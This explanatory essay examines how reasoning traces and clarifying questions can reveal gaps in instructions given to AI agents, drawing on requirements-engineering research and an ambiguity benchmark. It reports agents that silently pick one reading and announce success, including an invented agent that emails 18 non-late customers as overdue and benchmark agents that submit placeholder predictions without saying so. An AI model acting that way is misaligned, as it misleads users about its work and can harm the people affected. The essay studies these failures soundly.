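# Reading a model's reasoning to find gaps in human instructions

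## Underspecified instructions, reasoning traces and clarifying questions

People instruct large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in ordinary language. The model now often works as an agent, carrying out the task itself with tools such as a mailbox or a database. The instructions usually leave something open, which the model has to settle before it can act. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person who reads it may find a decision they did not know they had left to the model. The model could also stop and ask a clarifying question. Both can reveal an omission, but they depend on different conditions.

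Suppose the owner of a small wholesale firm connects an agent to the firm's accounts and mailbox and types, "Email the customers who haven't paid." The accounts list 41 customers who owe money, 23 of whom are past the due date. Three customers have paid part of their bill. Two are withholding payment because their goods arrived damaged, and a colleague has marked those invoices as disputed. The instruction does not settle whether to email all 41 customers or only the 23, whether someone who has paid part of a bill "hasn't paid", whether to chase the two with a complaint, or whether the email should be a friendly reminder or a final warning.

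The agent's reasoning, in an invented and shortened form, might run like this:

> The user wants an email to customers who haven't paid. I'll query the accounts for every customer with a balance above zero. There are 41. Three have made part payments. "Haven't paid" could exclude them, but they still owe money, so I'll include them and state the remaining balance. I'll write a polite, firm reminder with the subject line "Overdue payment" and send it.

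The owner then sees one line: "Done. I've emailed payment reminders to the 41 customers with outstanding balances."

The agent's reasoning about part payments includes two possibilities and a reason for choosing between them, but it includes no such comparison for due dates. The agent settles on "a balance above zero" without noting that this is a decision, and 18 customers who have done nothing wrong receive an email headed "Overdue payment". The reasoning never mentions the disputed invoices. An owner who knows that about twenty customers are late might question the number 41, but nothing else in the final message gives her a reason to look further. An agent makes a *silent commitment* when it acts on one understanding of an instruction without telling the user that others were possible. This agent made one even about the part payments, because it weighed two possibilities and didn't tell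 the owner.

Before sending anything, the agent could have asked her a *clarifying question*: "Do you mean only the 23 customers whose payment is late, or all 41 who owe something?" Or it could have stated its choice in a draft plan as a *flagged assumption*, which she could overrule. Either would have spared the 18 customers who owed money but weren't late. But the agent can do these things only if it notices that the instruction has two possible meanings, and the only ambiguity it noticed here was about part payments, which may be the point the owner cares about least.

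### Ambiguity, missing information and harmful gaps

"Haven't paid" is ambiguous because it can mean "have paid nothing" or "have not paid in full". The instruction doesn't specify the email's tone at all. People call many kinds of open points ambiguous in everyday speech, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have found it useful to distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, vagueness and sensitivity to context. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) treat ambiguity as a property of the language, and call a request underspecified when the request and all the available context still don't determine what the agent should do. In *AmbiK* (2025), a set of test tasks for kitchen robots, "Put the cup on the kitchen table" is unclear in a room with several cups, unless the previous request was for the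 ceramic one. Similarly, a note in the firm's files that reminders go only to late payers would settle the question about due dates without any change to the instruction.

Usage of the term "underspecification" varies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for requests that lack a critical piece of information, and uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several complete answers. A broader sense that covers both is more convenient for reading a model's reasoning, because the model has to pick something in either case. In this sense, an instruction is underspecified if it leaves open, for whatever reason, a choice that the result depends on, and each such choice is a *gap*.

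Let *I* be an instruction and *C* its context. A *reading* is a way of understanding *I* that its wording and *C* allow, and *R*(*I*, *C*) is the set of all readings. The instruction is underspecified if this set has more than one member. Each reading *r* leads to an outcome *o*(*r*), and a gap is *harmful* if its different readings lead to outcomes the user would not find equally acceptable. If each of the four gaps in the owner's six-word instruction has two possible answers, independent of one another, the instruction allows 2⁴ = 16 readings, and the agent acts on one of them.

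Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, define ambiguity in nearly the same way, as a query with more than one valid solution. Their example is "seniority", which might mean age, rank or joining date. They also define the smallest set of specifications needed to identify the solution a particular user wants. Any reasonable assumption will do for details outside that set. So whether a gap is harmful depends on the user as well as the sentence, since not every owner cares what hour the emails go out. The queries in their three test sets needed between 1.16 and 1.55 specifications on average, so the owner's sentence, which needs four, is a hard case by the standards of this research.

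The harm from missing information can also be measured by experiment. Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from complete tasks and ran agents on what remained. They called an omission outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded but the runs ended differently, and benign if the agents reliably inferred the missing piece. Of 233 variants built from simulated office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and only 15 benign. The procedure favoured pieces that looked important, so these proportions are not an estimate for everyday requests. The wording left in the task also mattered. Replacing a detail with a vague stand-in such as "the file" often led agents into confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting it outright might at least let them notice that something was missing. "Haven't paid" is much closer to a vague stand-in than to a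 deletion.

The researchers discarded the last 18 variants because the deletion had produced a new task. For example, deleting the age range from a request to find users between 18 and 34 leaves a complete request to find all users. Excluding such variants is sensible for a benchmark, but people do forget details like this. The formal definition does not catch the omission either, because the request has only one reading, which is not what the person meant. A record of the agent's work could still help, since the person might notice that the agent had not filtered by age.

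*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a problem's ambiguity from the model's uncertainty about it, because a model may be uncertain about a clear task that is too difficult. Confidence about an ambiguous task is more worrying for the owner, whose agent did not hesitate over the due dates.

### Why people leave things out

It would be odd to call the owner careless for not explaining what "paid" means. In *Logic and Conversation*, the classic philosophical account of how people convey more than they literally say, Grice (1975) describes talk as a cooperative effort in which each participant expects the other to contribute what their shared purpose requires. His maxims of Quantity call for as much information as the exchange needs and no more, and his maxims of Manner include both "Avoid ambiguity" and "Be brief". If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects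 his helper to hand him four, not two or six. He was less sure of the rule against saying too much, because doing so might only waste time, but he noted that listeners may look for a point in the extra information. A bookkeeper who received two paragraphs on the meaning of "paid" would wonder what had gone wrong.

How much a speaker can safely leave out depends on what the listener already knows. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term *common ground* for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share. People add to it by *grounding*, which means establishing that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. Perfect wording takes time to plan, and speakers sometimes know too little about the listener to design it. So people minimise their combined effort. Offering a rough phrase and letting the listener query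 it often takes less effort than polishing the phrase beforehand.

The arrangement relies on the listener doing a share of the work, and an AI agent may not do its share. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that the other party has understood, and that a common form of it is the relevant next turn: someone who answers a question has presumably understood it. An agent that starts work immediately supplies this kind of evidence however it has interpreted the instruction. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists a tendency towards single-turn responses and leaving the burden of alignment to the person among the habits that earlier research found harmful to grounding.

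Speakers also leave out context that they wrongly believe the listener shares. In the owner's firm, "hasn't paid" may have meant "is late" for years. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says that developers who write prompts for AI products similarly expect the model to fill gaps with common sense, as a person would. In tests on models from 2024 and early 2025, the models did so fairly often. In 41.1% of cases, the output met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. Newer models probably guess better, but leaving disputed invoices alone is a conditional requirement too. People can also fail to pass on details they have. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey fully specified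 instructions through a chat interface and got the whole instruction across only 34% of the time.

People sometimes leave a preference out of an instruction because they haven't formed it yet. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes from two decades of experiments that people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them. In one experiment, at a Las Vegas casino, participants chose between a likely modest win and an unlikely large one, and later named a selling price for each bet. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the other bet. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, found something comparable in writing. Their interface samples several drafts from a model, identifies how their style varies and offers those variations as sliders. Participants valued the sliders, but 15 of the 16 said they would not have thought of those changes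 themselves and typed them as instructions. The study is small and concerns only style, but the tone of a payment reminder is a matter of style. The owner could have answered a question about the due dates at once, but she may not know how firm the email should be until she sees a draft, and on Slovic's evidence her answer will depend partly on how the agent asks.

### Traces, summaries and action logs

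A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes before or between its actions and its answer. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Changes to How coding agents work*, compares it to a person thinking out loud. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* gives its length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Anthropic's page on Claude, *Thinking*, describes a model that restates the request, tries approaches, abandons those that fail and uses all this in its answer. The restatement is a likely place to see how the model interpreted the user's instruction, because it puts the instruction into other words.

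A *reasoning summary* is a shortened version of the trace. OpenAI and Anthropic don't return the raw trace to developers, but both offer a summary, which Anthropic has a different model write. A summary can include choices that don't show in the answer. In a sample from OpenAI's documentation, the question is what the capital of France is, and the summary mentions the idea of adding a hint of Paris's charm, but the answer only names the city. For the owner's request, a summary might read "Found 41 customers with outstanding balances and prepared reminders." That would keep the clue about due dates but omit the deliberation about part payments.

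An *action log* records what the agent did, such as opening pages, changing files and running commands. In Willison's example of a single entry, a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs a call to a weather tool with the city's name in it, and the surrounding software returns the temperature. The owner's log would contain a database query with the condition "balance > 0", its 41 results and 41 sent emails. The log is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't include the agent's reasons or the alternatives it rejected, so she would have to work out for herself that the query ignores due dates. Passi and Singh (2026) studied scientists testing agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they point out that an agent's working may contain assumptions and shortcuts that are invisible in the final result, so they want users to be able to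 connect the result to the work behind it.

All three differ from an explanation that the model writes afterwards. If a customer complains and the owner asks the agent why it emailed that customer, the model writes new text in answer to a pointed question, after the emails have gone out. It could produce a plausible answer from the action log alone, whatever had happened at the time. A log entry is made at the time of the action and contains no justification for it. A trace comes before the action and can influence it, which a later explanation cannot. This order does not prove that the trace contains what actually determined the action, a property that researchers call *faithfulness* and test separately. A summary is harder to classify because it is a second model's account of text that the first model wrote while working.

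### How a trace can reveal a gap

For the owner to discover a gap by reading, the model must write its choice down, the product must show her that part of the text, she must read it, and she must recognise that the choice is not what she meant. The chance of discovery is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(written) × P(shown | written) × P(read | shown) × P(recognised | read)

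If each were 80%, a made-up figure, the trace would reveal about 41% of gaps.

The owner can find the gap about part payments more easily than the one about due dates. The trace names both readings of a part payment, so anyone who reads that sentence can see that there was something to decide. The choice about due dates appears only in the phrase "a balance above zero". The owner has to realise that this includes people who are not late, and she may miss it because she already has her own meaning of "haven't paid" in mind. She is almost certain to read a clarifying question, because the work waits for her answer, and the question spells out the alternatives. But the agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it, while a trace can reveal a gap that the agent missed.

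Neither method brings up the disputed invoices. The agent never considered them, so it didn't ask about them and its trace doesn't mention them. The owner might still notice the omission if she happened to remember the damaged goods. Otherwise she would have to check the instruction itself for omissions, as requirements engineers do with software specifications before anyone builds the software.

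## How requirements engineers find gaps in written instructions

Requirements engineers work out what a piece of software should do and write it down for the people who will build it. They mostly write in ordinary language, so they face the owner's problem on a larger scale. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, by Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, examines a sentence that might appear in the specification of a library's lending system: "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month." The time limit may apply only to the notification, or to the deletion as well. If the month starts on 30 January, it's unclear when it ends. The notification could be for the user or for the user's manager, and it's unclear whether it must arrive or only be sent. A programmer could easily start work without noticing any of these ambiguities.

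### Ambiguity that readers don't notice

Ezzini, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *TAPHSIR*, call ambiguity *acknowledged* when a reader sees two meanings in a sentence and so can ask which one the author intended. Ambiguity is *unacknowledged* when several people understand a sentence differently and each is confident of their own reading, so nobody raises it at a review meeting. The owner's agent acknowledged the ambiguity about part payments, at least in its reasoning, but not the one about due dates.

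Ezzini and colleagues measured how often this happens with pronouns. Two trained annotators marked what each of 737 pronouns referred to in 22 industrial specifications. The researchers counted 342 of the pronouns as ambiguous. In about 87% of these cases, or roughly four in ten of all the pronouns, the annotators chose different referents and neither expressed any doubt. The annotators came from outside the projects, so the projects' own engineers might have disagreed less, and some of the differences may have been slips.

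Authors are in a worse position than these annotators because they knew what they meant before they wrote a sentence, so that meaning occurs to them first when they reread it. Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, uses the term *subconscious disambiguation* for when readers assume that their first understanding of a sentence is the only possible one. Ribeiro searched three specifications, totalling 277 pages, for kinds of ambiguity that people seldom recognise, such as a "this" that could refer to several things. She found 18 cases, although the teams had already inspected the documents repeatedly. She then asked the chief requirements engineers about the four cases that seemed most likely to cause trouble, and none of the engineers had been aware of the ambiguity.

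Most ambiguity doesn't mislead anyone. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, ran 102 requirements from a Dutch software project through an automatic parser, which found an average of 33 possible grammatical structures per requirement. People would never consider most of these. Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues distinguished *nocuous* ambiguity, which leads different readers to different interpretations, from innocuous ambiguity, which everyone resolves in the same way. Whether an ambiguity is nocuous depends on the readers as well as the text, so a sentence that a firm's bookkeepers all interpret the same way may become nocuous when an agent reads it.

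A nocuous ambiguity can still be a harmless gap. If the owner and the agent disagree about whether someone who has paid half "hasn't paid", the ambiguity is nocuous, but the owner may be happy for those three customers to get a reminder. Gervasi and colleagues make a related point that ambiguity depends on the reader's purpose, since a requirement whose readings would all cost the same to implement is unambiguous to someone who only has to estimate the cost.

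### Inspecting the wording

The oldest method is to have people read the text for problems. In a checklist inspection, reviewers compare each requirement with a list of known problems, such as vague words or a phrase that could attach to two parts of the sentence. De Bruijn and Dekkers used such a list on their 102 requirements. Two reviewers marked problems separately, revised their marks after seeing each other's, and then met to settle the remaining differences. They flagged 82 requirements, 58 of them for vagueness.

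A variation is to give each reviewer a role, which Jama Software's *How to Avoid Ambiguous Requirements in Software Engineering* calls perspective-based reading. A reviewer reading the owner's instruction as an accountant would probably ask about due dates, and one reading it as the head of customer service might think of the damaged goods, two issues that a checklist of suspicious words would not bring up.

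Software can do part of the inspection. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, define *requirements smells* as concrete symptoms of a defect in a requirement, by analogy with "code smells" in programming. Their tool reduces words to their base forms, labels the parts of speech and looks for eight kinds of symptom taken from an international standard, including superlatives, negative terms and loopholes such as "as far as possible". For example, a requirement that a sensor work with "sufficient accuracy" has a smell because nobody can test it without knowing how much accuracy is sufficient. In documents from three companies and a university course, the tool had an average precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) of 59% and an average recall (the share of actual smells it found) of 82%, though both varied widely.

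Such a check would raise few, if any, warnings about "Email the customers who haven't paid." The tool looks for wording that often causes trouble, so it might flag the negative but not "paid", which is an ordinary verb. It would therefore miss the owner's problem, which comes from what her firm means by "paid".

A tool's measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as ambiguous. Femmer and colleagues report that a tool by Gleich and colleagues had a precision of 34% when judged against the passages that people had highlighted as ambiguous, and 97% when judged against a standard based mostly on written guidelines. The guidelines evidently covered many passages that the people had not marked. Some of these were probably harmless, and some may have contained ambiguity that the people had resolved without noticing.

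Controlled comparisons of people and tools are scarce. In *Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories*, Dalpiaz, Schalk and colleagues compared manual inspection with a tool for finding terms that might or might not mean the same thing in user stories, which are short statements of what a certain kind of user wants. Manual inspection had significantly higher recall (p ≤ 0.01) and higher precision, though the difference in precision was not significant. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (Zakeri-Nasrabadi and Parsa, 2024) compares detection tools and reports a precision of 51% and a recall of only 25% for the same tool. Dalpiaz and colleagues found the work slow even with the tool's help, and suggest combining manual inspection with an improved version of the tool.

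### Comparing several people's readings

Another approach is to test how people interpret the text rather than examine its wording. In an ambiguity poll, a technique associated with Gause and Weinberg, several people read the same text and separately answer a question about it, preferably one with a numerical answer. If the owner asked three colleagues how many customers should get the email and heard 41, 23 and 21, she would know that her sentence was unclear, even if none of them had noticed any ambiguity.

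De Bruijn and Dekkers did something similar with whole requirements. Three experienced engineers who knew nothing about the project spent two and a half days writing down how they understood each of the 102 requirements. They then compared notes for half a day and had to support any difference they claimed with an argument or example. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and had three interpretations of the remaining 25.

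The same requirements had gone through the checklist inspection, so its warnings could be compared with the panel's actual disagreements. The inspection flagged about 85% of the requirements that the panel had read in different ways and missed ten. About a third of its warnings were about requirements that all three engineers had understood alike. The researchers re-examined five of the ten misses. In three, the panel's disagreement had exposed an ambiguity that the checklist reviewers had overlooked. In another, one engineer had simplified the requirement and dropped important details, which no inspection of the wording could have predicted.

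Engineers can agree on how to read a requirement that still has a gap, so agreement is weaker evidence about a requirement's clarity than disagreement. One requirement called for an overview of old and new values with "difference percentages", and all three engineers took this to mean the difference between the two values as a percentage. De Bruijn and Dekkers point out that this reading still doesn't determine whether to divide by the old value or the new one. An increase from 80 to 100 is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one.

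Panels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate them. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) had language models interpret requirements using three collections of Wikipedia articles, meant to represent a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. Their method flags a requirement if the three interpretations differ too much. For instance, "real-time" might mean milliseconds to a software engineer and hourly updates to a manager. The best of the four models tested reached a recall of 0.75. The simulated readers differ only in the breadth of their background material on the subject, whereas a real manager and engineer also want different things.

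### The hemodialysis audit

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a way to compare readings exactly by computer. The study used 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated each requirement into a logical formula five times, with enough randomness for the translations to differ. A program called a solver then compared the formulas in pairs.

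Let *C* stand for background facts, such as that a flow rate can't be negative, and let *ρ*ₐ and *ρ*ᵦ be two translations of the same requirement. They agree if neither of these formulas has a solution:

*C* ∧ *ρ*ₐ ∧ ¬*ρ*ᵦ  and  *C* ∧ *ρ*ᵦ ∧ ¬*ρ*ₐ

The solver checks whether any state of the machine satisfies one translation and violates the other. If one does, the solver gives that state as an example.

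One requirement sets a limit of 0.2 mL on the volume of air when the flow through a sensor is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min". The next sets a limit of 0.3 mL for 200 to 400 mL/min. With *f* for the flow and *L* for the limit, two translations of the lower range might be:

*ρ*ₐ: 0 ≤ *f* ≤ 200 ⇒ *L* = 0.2

*ρ*ᵦ: 0 ≤ *f* < 200 ⇒ *L* = 0.2

At a flow of exactly 200 mL/min and a limit of 0.3 mL, the machine violates *ρ*ₐ but satisfies *ρ*ᵦ, which imposes no requirement at that flow. The model's translations disagreed at exactly this point. The machine has to apply two different limits at once if both ranges include 200, and has no limit there if neither does. A person skimming the two sentences would probably see two adjoining ranges and miss the problem.

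The procedure flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The model then received the solver's examples and rewrote the 12 until its translations agreed. In the new wording, the lower range includes 200 and the upper one starts just above it, so the limit at 200 mL/min is 0.2 mL, the stricter of the two. That may well be right, but the model chose it. A more worrying rewrite changed a requirement for a pump to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" to "exactly the set rate", which removed the option of setting a volume.

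All 12 rewritten requirements produced consistent translations, so the model now interprets each one in a single way, though that may not be the way the author meant. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether the rewrites match the author's intent, and their system gives the final wording to the user for review. The solver's example may be the most useful part of the audit for an author, because a clinician can answer "What should happen at exactly 200?" without knowing any logic.

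The audit can also miss ambiguity because all five translations come from the same model. Hall and Eiers observe that a model tends to default to the reading that was most common in its training data. If all five translations use that reading, the requirement passes. Like the three engineers with their percentages, the translations can agree on something that the text doesn't settle.

### Interviews, restatement and prototypes

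An interview can bring up the owner's disputed invoices, which inspection and a poll would not reliably do because nothing in her sentence refers to them. The interviewer can ask about things nobody has written down, or ask the owner to walk through a case from start to finish. If asked what happens after a customer receives damaged goods, she would probably mention that the customer withholds payment.

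*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) cites a classification of ambiguities in interviews by Ferrari and colleagues, who studied conversations between customers and analysts. An analyst may find a remark unclear, see several meanings in it, settle on the wrong meaning or settle on the right one. An analyst who settles on the wrong meaning has no reason to ask a follow-up question. A second person who listens to a recording may catch the mistake and suggest a question for the next meeting. This review takes more time, and Korn and colleagues already list the time and skill that interviews require among their main drawbacks.

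Developers often don't ask for clarification even when they can. K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd*, examined 50 feature requests for the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon, both open-source projects. They judged 34 of the requests to be ambiguous, incomplete or both. In 39 of the 50 discussions, the developers asked for no clarification and instead built the feature, closed the request or pointed to something that already existed. When they did ask, they mostly wanted to know what the user was trying to achieve. Some of this is sensible, since developers have little reason to clarify a request they are going to reject.

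Restatement needs less preparation than an interview. The analyst restates the instructions as they understood them, and the author corrects any mistakes. This works only if the restatement is more specific than the original. The owner would say yes to "So you want to remind the customers who haven't paid", and the analyst would learn nothing. "So you want to remind all 41 customers with a balance above zero" might make her reconsider.

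Hall and Eiers automated restatement. They had the model turn its formulas back into English and then translate that English into formulas again. For all 64 requirements, the new formulas were equivalent to the old ones. For a second device, a pump for pain medication, 135 of the 144 requirements matched at once and the other nine matched after one round of repair. The check shows that little gets lost between English and logic, but not that the original translation was right, because a misread requirement can also pass. Only the person who wrote the requirement can recognise the misreading, and this check doesn't send them the restatement.

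A prototype lets the author try out one reading of their instructions. K C and colleagues noticed that users who included mockups, code or links to similar features typically got faster and more favourable responses. These users may also have been better at explaining themselves, so the mockups weren't necessarily the cause. The argument for prototypes is strongest where people don't yet know what they want, as with the tone of the owner's reminder. Prototypes used to be expensive to build, but an agent can draft an email in seconds.

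### How much ambiguity costs

Requirements engineers make all this effort because they believe ambiguity does damage. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned that customers and developers can disagree about a requirement without knowing it, and that disastrous failures can follow. Ribeiro cites an estimate that a defect costs at least 14 times as much to fix if it is found during testing rather than while the requirements are being written. Studies that traced actual defects to their causes have been much less alarming.

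De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of the most serious problems in a failed project and found that only one was due to ambiguity, although they had picked five of the 40 because ambiguity seemed a likely cause. The contractor had blamed the ambiguous requirements for the failure. The project took over 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000, and the customer cancelled it in 2009 after testers had found more than 100 blocking problems. The one problem due to ambiguity came from a requirement for batch processing to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and speeding it up took about 550 hours, or 2% of the overrun. Philippo and colleagues, whose study Ribeiro summarises, examined a successful project and attributed three of 100 defects to ambiguity, all of them cheap to repair.

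Ribeiro objected that both studies had relied on random samples, which could easily miss a rare but very expensive ambiguity. She tried to find one by searching for ambiguities that people overlook, but did not succeed. In each of the four cases she raised with the chief engineers, the whole team had unconsciously settled on the same reading, and no damage had followed. She concluded that her work had strengthened the findings she set out to challenge. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, went further and argued that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading, whether they are conscious of it or not.

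The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because it comes from three projects at one company and from engineers' judgements about their own work. But it fits the earlier results, and together they make it hard to argue that ambiguity is a leading cause of failed software projects.

They are less reassuring about instructions to an AI agent. The engineers in Ribeiro's projects knew how the business worked and talked to each other throughout. De Bruijn and Dekkers' contractor knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, and held workshops with the customer to clarify them. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document that looks good might be more dangerous, because developers would question it less. The owner's short sentence also looks clear, and her agent had no years of experience in the firm and no workshop to clarify what she meant.

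The Dutch project also shows how much the definition of ambiguity matters. The researchers could find no corresponding requirement for five of the 40 problems. The contractor had accepted another 27 as its own mistakes, but the researchers looked more closely at 13 of these and found no requirement for nine of them either. So at least 14 problems concerned something the document didn't mention, while only one arose from an ambiguous sentence. Many of the nine were comments on design choices that the customer had deliberately left to the contractor, so not all of them were failures of the specification. Still, the customer's side often found out what it wanted by seeing what it had received. If the same holds for instructions to agents, missing information deserves more attention than double meanings.

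Closing a gap is also not always worthwhile. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements, which took half a day and raised their average length from 25 words to 46. A review panel then found four of the five unambiguous, but the new versions prescribed particular solutions and restricted the developers more than the customer wanted. Gervasi and colleagues add that a customer may use a vague term because they have no preference, while the analyst insists on making it precise.

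### The trace as another reader's interpretation

Checklists and smell detectors help an author find places to check. Panels, restatements and prototypes show the author how someone else understood the text, and a reasoning trace can do the same. The agent's phrase "a balance above zero" restates "haven't paid" specifically enough for the owner to see whether it is wrong. The agent wrote it in the course of its work, so the owner only has to read it. But unlike an analyst, who restates a requirement and waits for the author to respond, the agent may go straight on to send the emails.

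A single trace also comes from a single reader. De Bruijn and Dekkers' panel had three interpretations of a quarter of the requirements, but each engineer working alone would have written down only one. To learn that readers interpret an instruction differently, the owner would have to run the agent several times and compare the results, as Hall and Eiers did with their translations.

Interviews, like clarifying questions, can draw out facts that aren't in the text. For example, an experienced analyst knows that businesses have disputed invoices and asks about them. The developers at Signal and Mastodon mostly didn't ask clarifying questions, even about requests that the researchers found unclear.

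## What reasoning traces record about gaps in an instruction

Reading a trace can reveal a gap in an instruction only if the model writes down its choice. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often agents do this.

### Named gaps, vague mentions and unmarked readings

In its trace, an agent can name a gap in the instruction, as the owner's agent did when it wrote that "haven't paid" could exclude the customers with part payments. It can also mention a gap vaguely, as in "I'll assume the balance is the right field to use," which hints at doubt but leaves the owner to work out the alternative. Or it can adopt one reading, such as "a balance above zero," as if the instruction allowed no other.

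A reasoning trace can help a user catch a misread instruction even when the model hasn't detected any ambiguity. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. One program keeps the first copy of each number, so 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another discards every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. If a model writes "Keep the numbers that occur exactly once" in its trace without detecting the ambiguity, it won't ask which result the user wants, but a user who wanted the first program would see the mistake immediately.

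If the model only repeats the instruction in its reasoning ("Now remove the duplicates"), the user has to check the code or the action log to see how the model interpreted it. The interpretation can also change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues had several models write five programs for each requirement and compared the programs in pairs. On one set of 164 tasks, 14% of GPT-4's pairs behaved differently in at least one test when the requirements were clear, compared with 28% for ambiguous versions of the same requirements.

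### Tasks with an unclear target or score

The fullest evidence on what agents write down comes from data science. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) gave agents a table of past records and had them train a statistical model to predict one of its columns. In one original task, about hourly demand for rental bikes, the prompt asks agents to predict "count", which is the name of a column in the table. To make the task ambiguous, the researchers renamed this column val_1, added an invented column called val_2 and changed the prompt to "predict value". They also replaced most of the other column names with codes.

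The invented column had to be a believable alternative to the real one. It contained the same values in a different order, which followed other patterns in the data. The researchers then added noise until, in most tasks, both columns were about equally easy to predict. They tried six methods of identifying the real column, from simple statistics to asking leading language models. The six methods were right between 49% and 63% of the time, which is statistically compatible with guessing.

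They built 51 pairs of tasks like this, each with a complete and an ambiguous version. In the ambiguous versions of another 61 pairs, the agent knows what to predict but not how the researchers will score its predictions. One task is to decide whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The original prompt names a score that depends on how well the agent's probabilities rank the photographs, so answering only yes or no loses points. The ambiguous prompt mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task".

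Under Stoisser and colleagues' rule for good behaviour, an agent should ask exactly when the set of readings *R*(*I*, *C*) has more than one member, which fits the earlier definition of an underspecified instruction. The agents in the main test had no way to ask, but they could have stated their assumption in the final answer or declined to choose.

On the ambiguous versions of the 51 target tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro trained on an unintended target in 39% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 43%, GPT-5.4 Nano in 47%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 59% and GPT-5.4 in 63%. These rates are not very surprising, because the agents had no way of knowing which of the two columns was right, and a random choice would be wrong half the time. Their real failure was handing over working programs and valid predictions with almost no warning. The five agents' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were between 0.10 and 0.29 lower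 than on the complete tasks.

Some of the wrong choices were carefully reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash inferred that the two columns in the bike task were casual and registered riders, which are both categories in the original data, and predicted their sum. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692. A user who read that reasoning would have known at once that something was wrong, because one of the columns was made up.

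When the score was missing, the agents failed in 16% to 62% of runs without telling the user why. In some of these runs they optimised for a different score, and in others they gave up and submitted a placeholder, such as the same prediction for every case.

### How often the traces named the gap

An agent that commits silently may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and carried on. To tell which, Stoisser and colleagues had a language model classify the trace (both reasoning and code) and the final answer of each ambiguous run, leaving out runs that had crashed or timed out. The table gives the results for the 51 target tasks as percentages of runs.

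| Agent | Trace names the gap | Trace mentions it vaguely | Trace doesn't mention it | Answer states the choice only | Answer invites correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 25 | 11 | 75 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 46 | 12 | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28 | 41 | 65 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 44 | 54 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 0 |

This is good evidence that traces can contain warnings that answers omit. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the gap in its traces in nearly two thirds of runs, but its answers never included a note like "I assumed val_1; let me know if you meant val_2". GPT-5.4 included such a note in 4% of runs, and the other agents never did.

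However, the trace's advantage over the final answer is smaller than those two columns suggest. In 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs, the answer stated which target the agent had used, although it didn't invite the user to change it. A user who knew which column she meant could have caught the error there without opening the trace. Claude Haiku 4.5's users would have had a harder time catching it, because its answers stated the choice in only 12% of runs and its traces almost never mentioned the gap.

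The traces gave almost no warning of the missing score. No agent named the gap in any run. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it vaguely in 9% of runs, and the other four never did. A likely reason is that agents see two oddly named columns side by side in the data and compare them, whereas nothing in the data draws attention to a missing score. The result is also consistent with Pu and colleagues' finding that vague stand-ins, such as "a standard evaluation procedure", often lead agents into confident assumptions. The owner's due dates are probably closer to the missing score than to the two columns, because "haven't paid" translates so easily into a database query that the agent never runs into a second candidate.

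The audit doesn't measure how often a person could have worked out an unmarked reading from the trace. In the target tasks, a person should have been able to do so in nearly every run, because the agent's code has to specify what the model should predict. A data scientist would find that line of code quickly, but the owner of a wholesale firm might not, even if told it was there.

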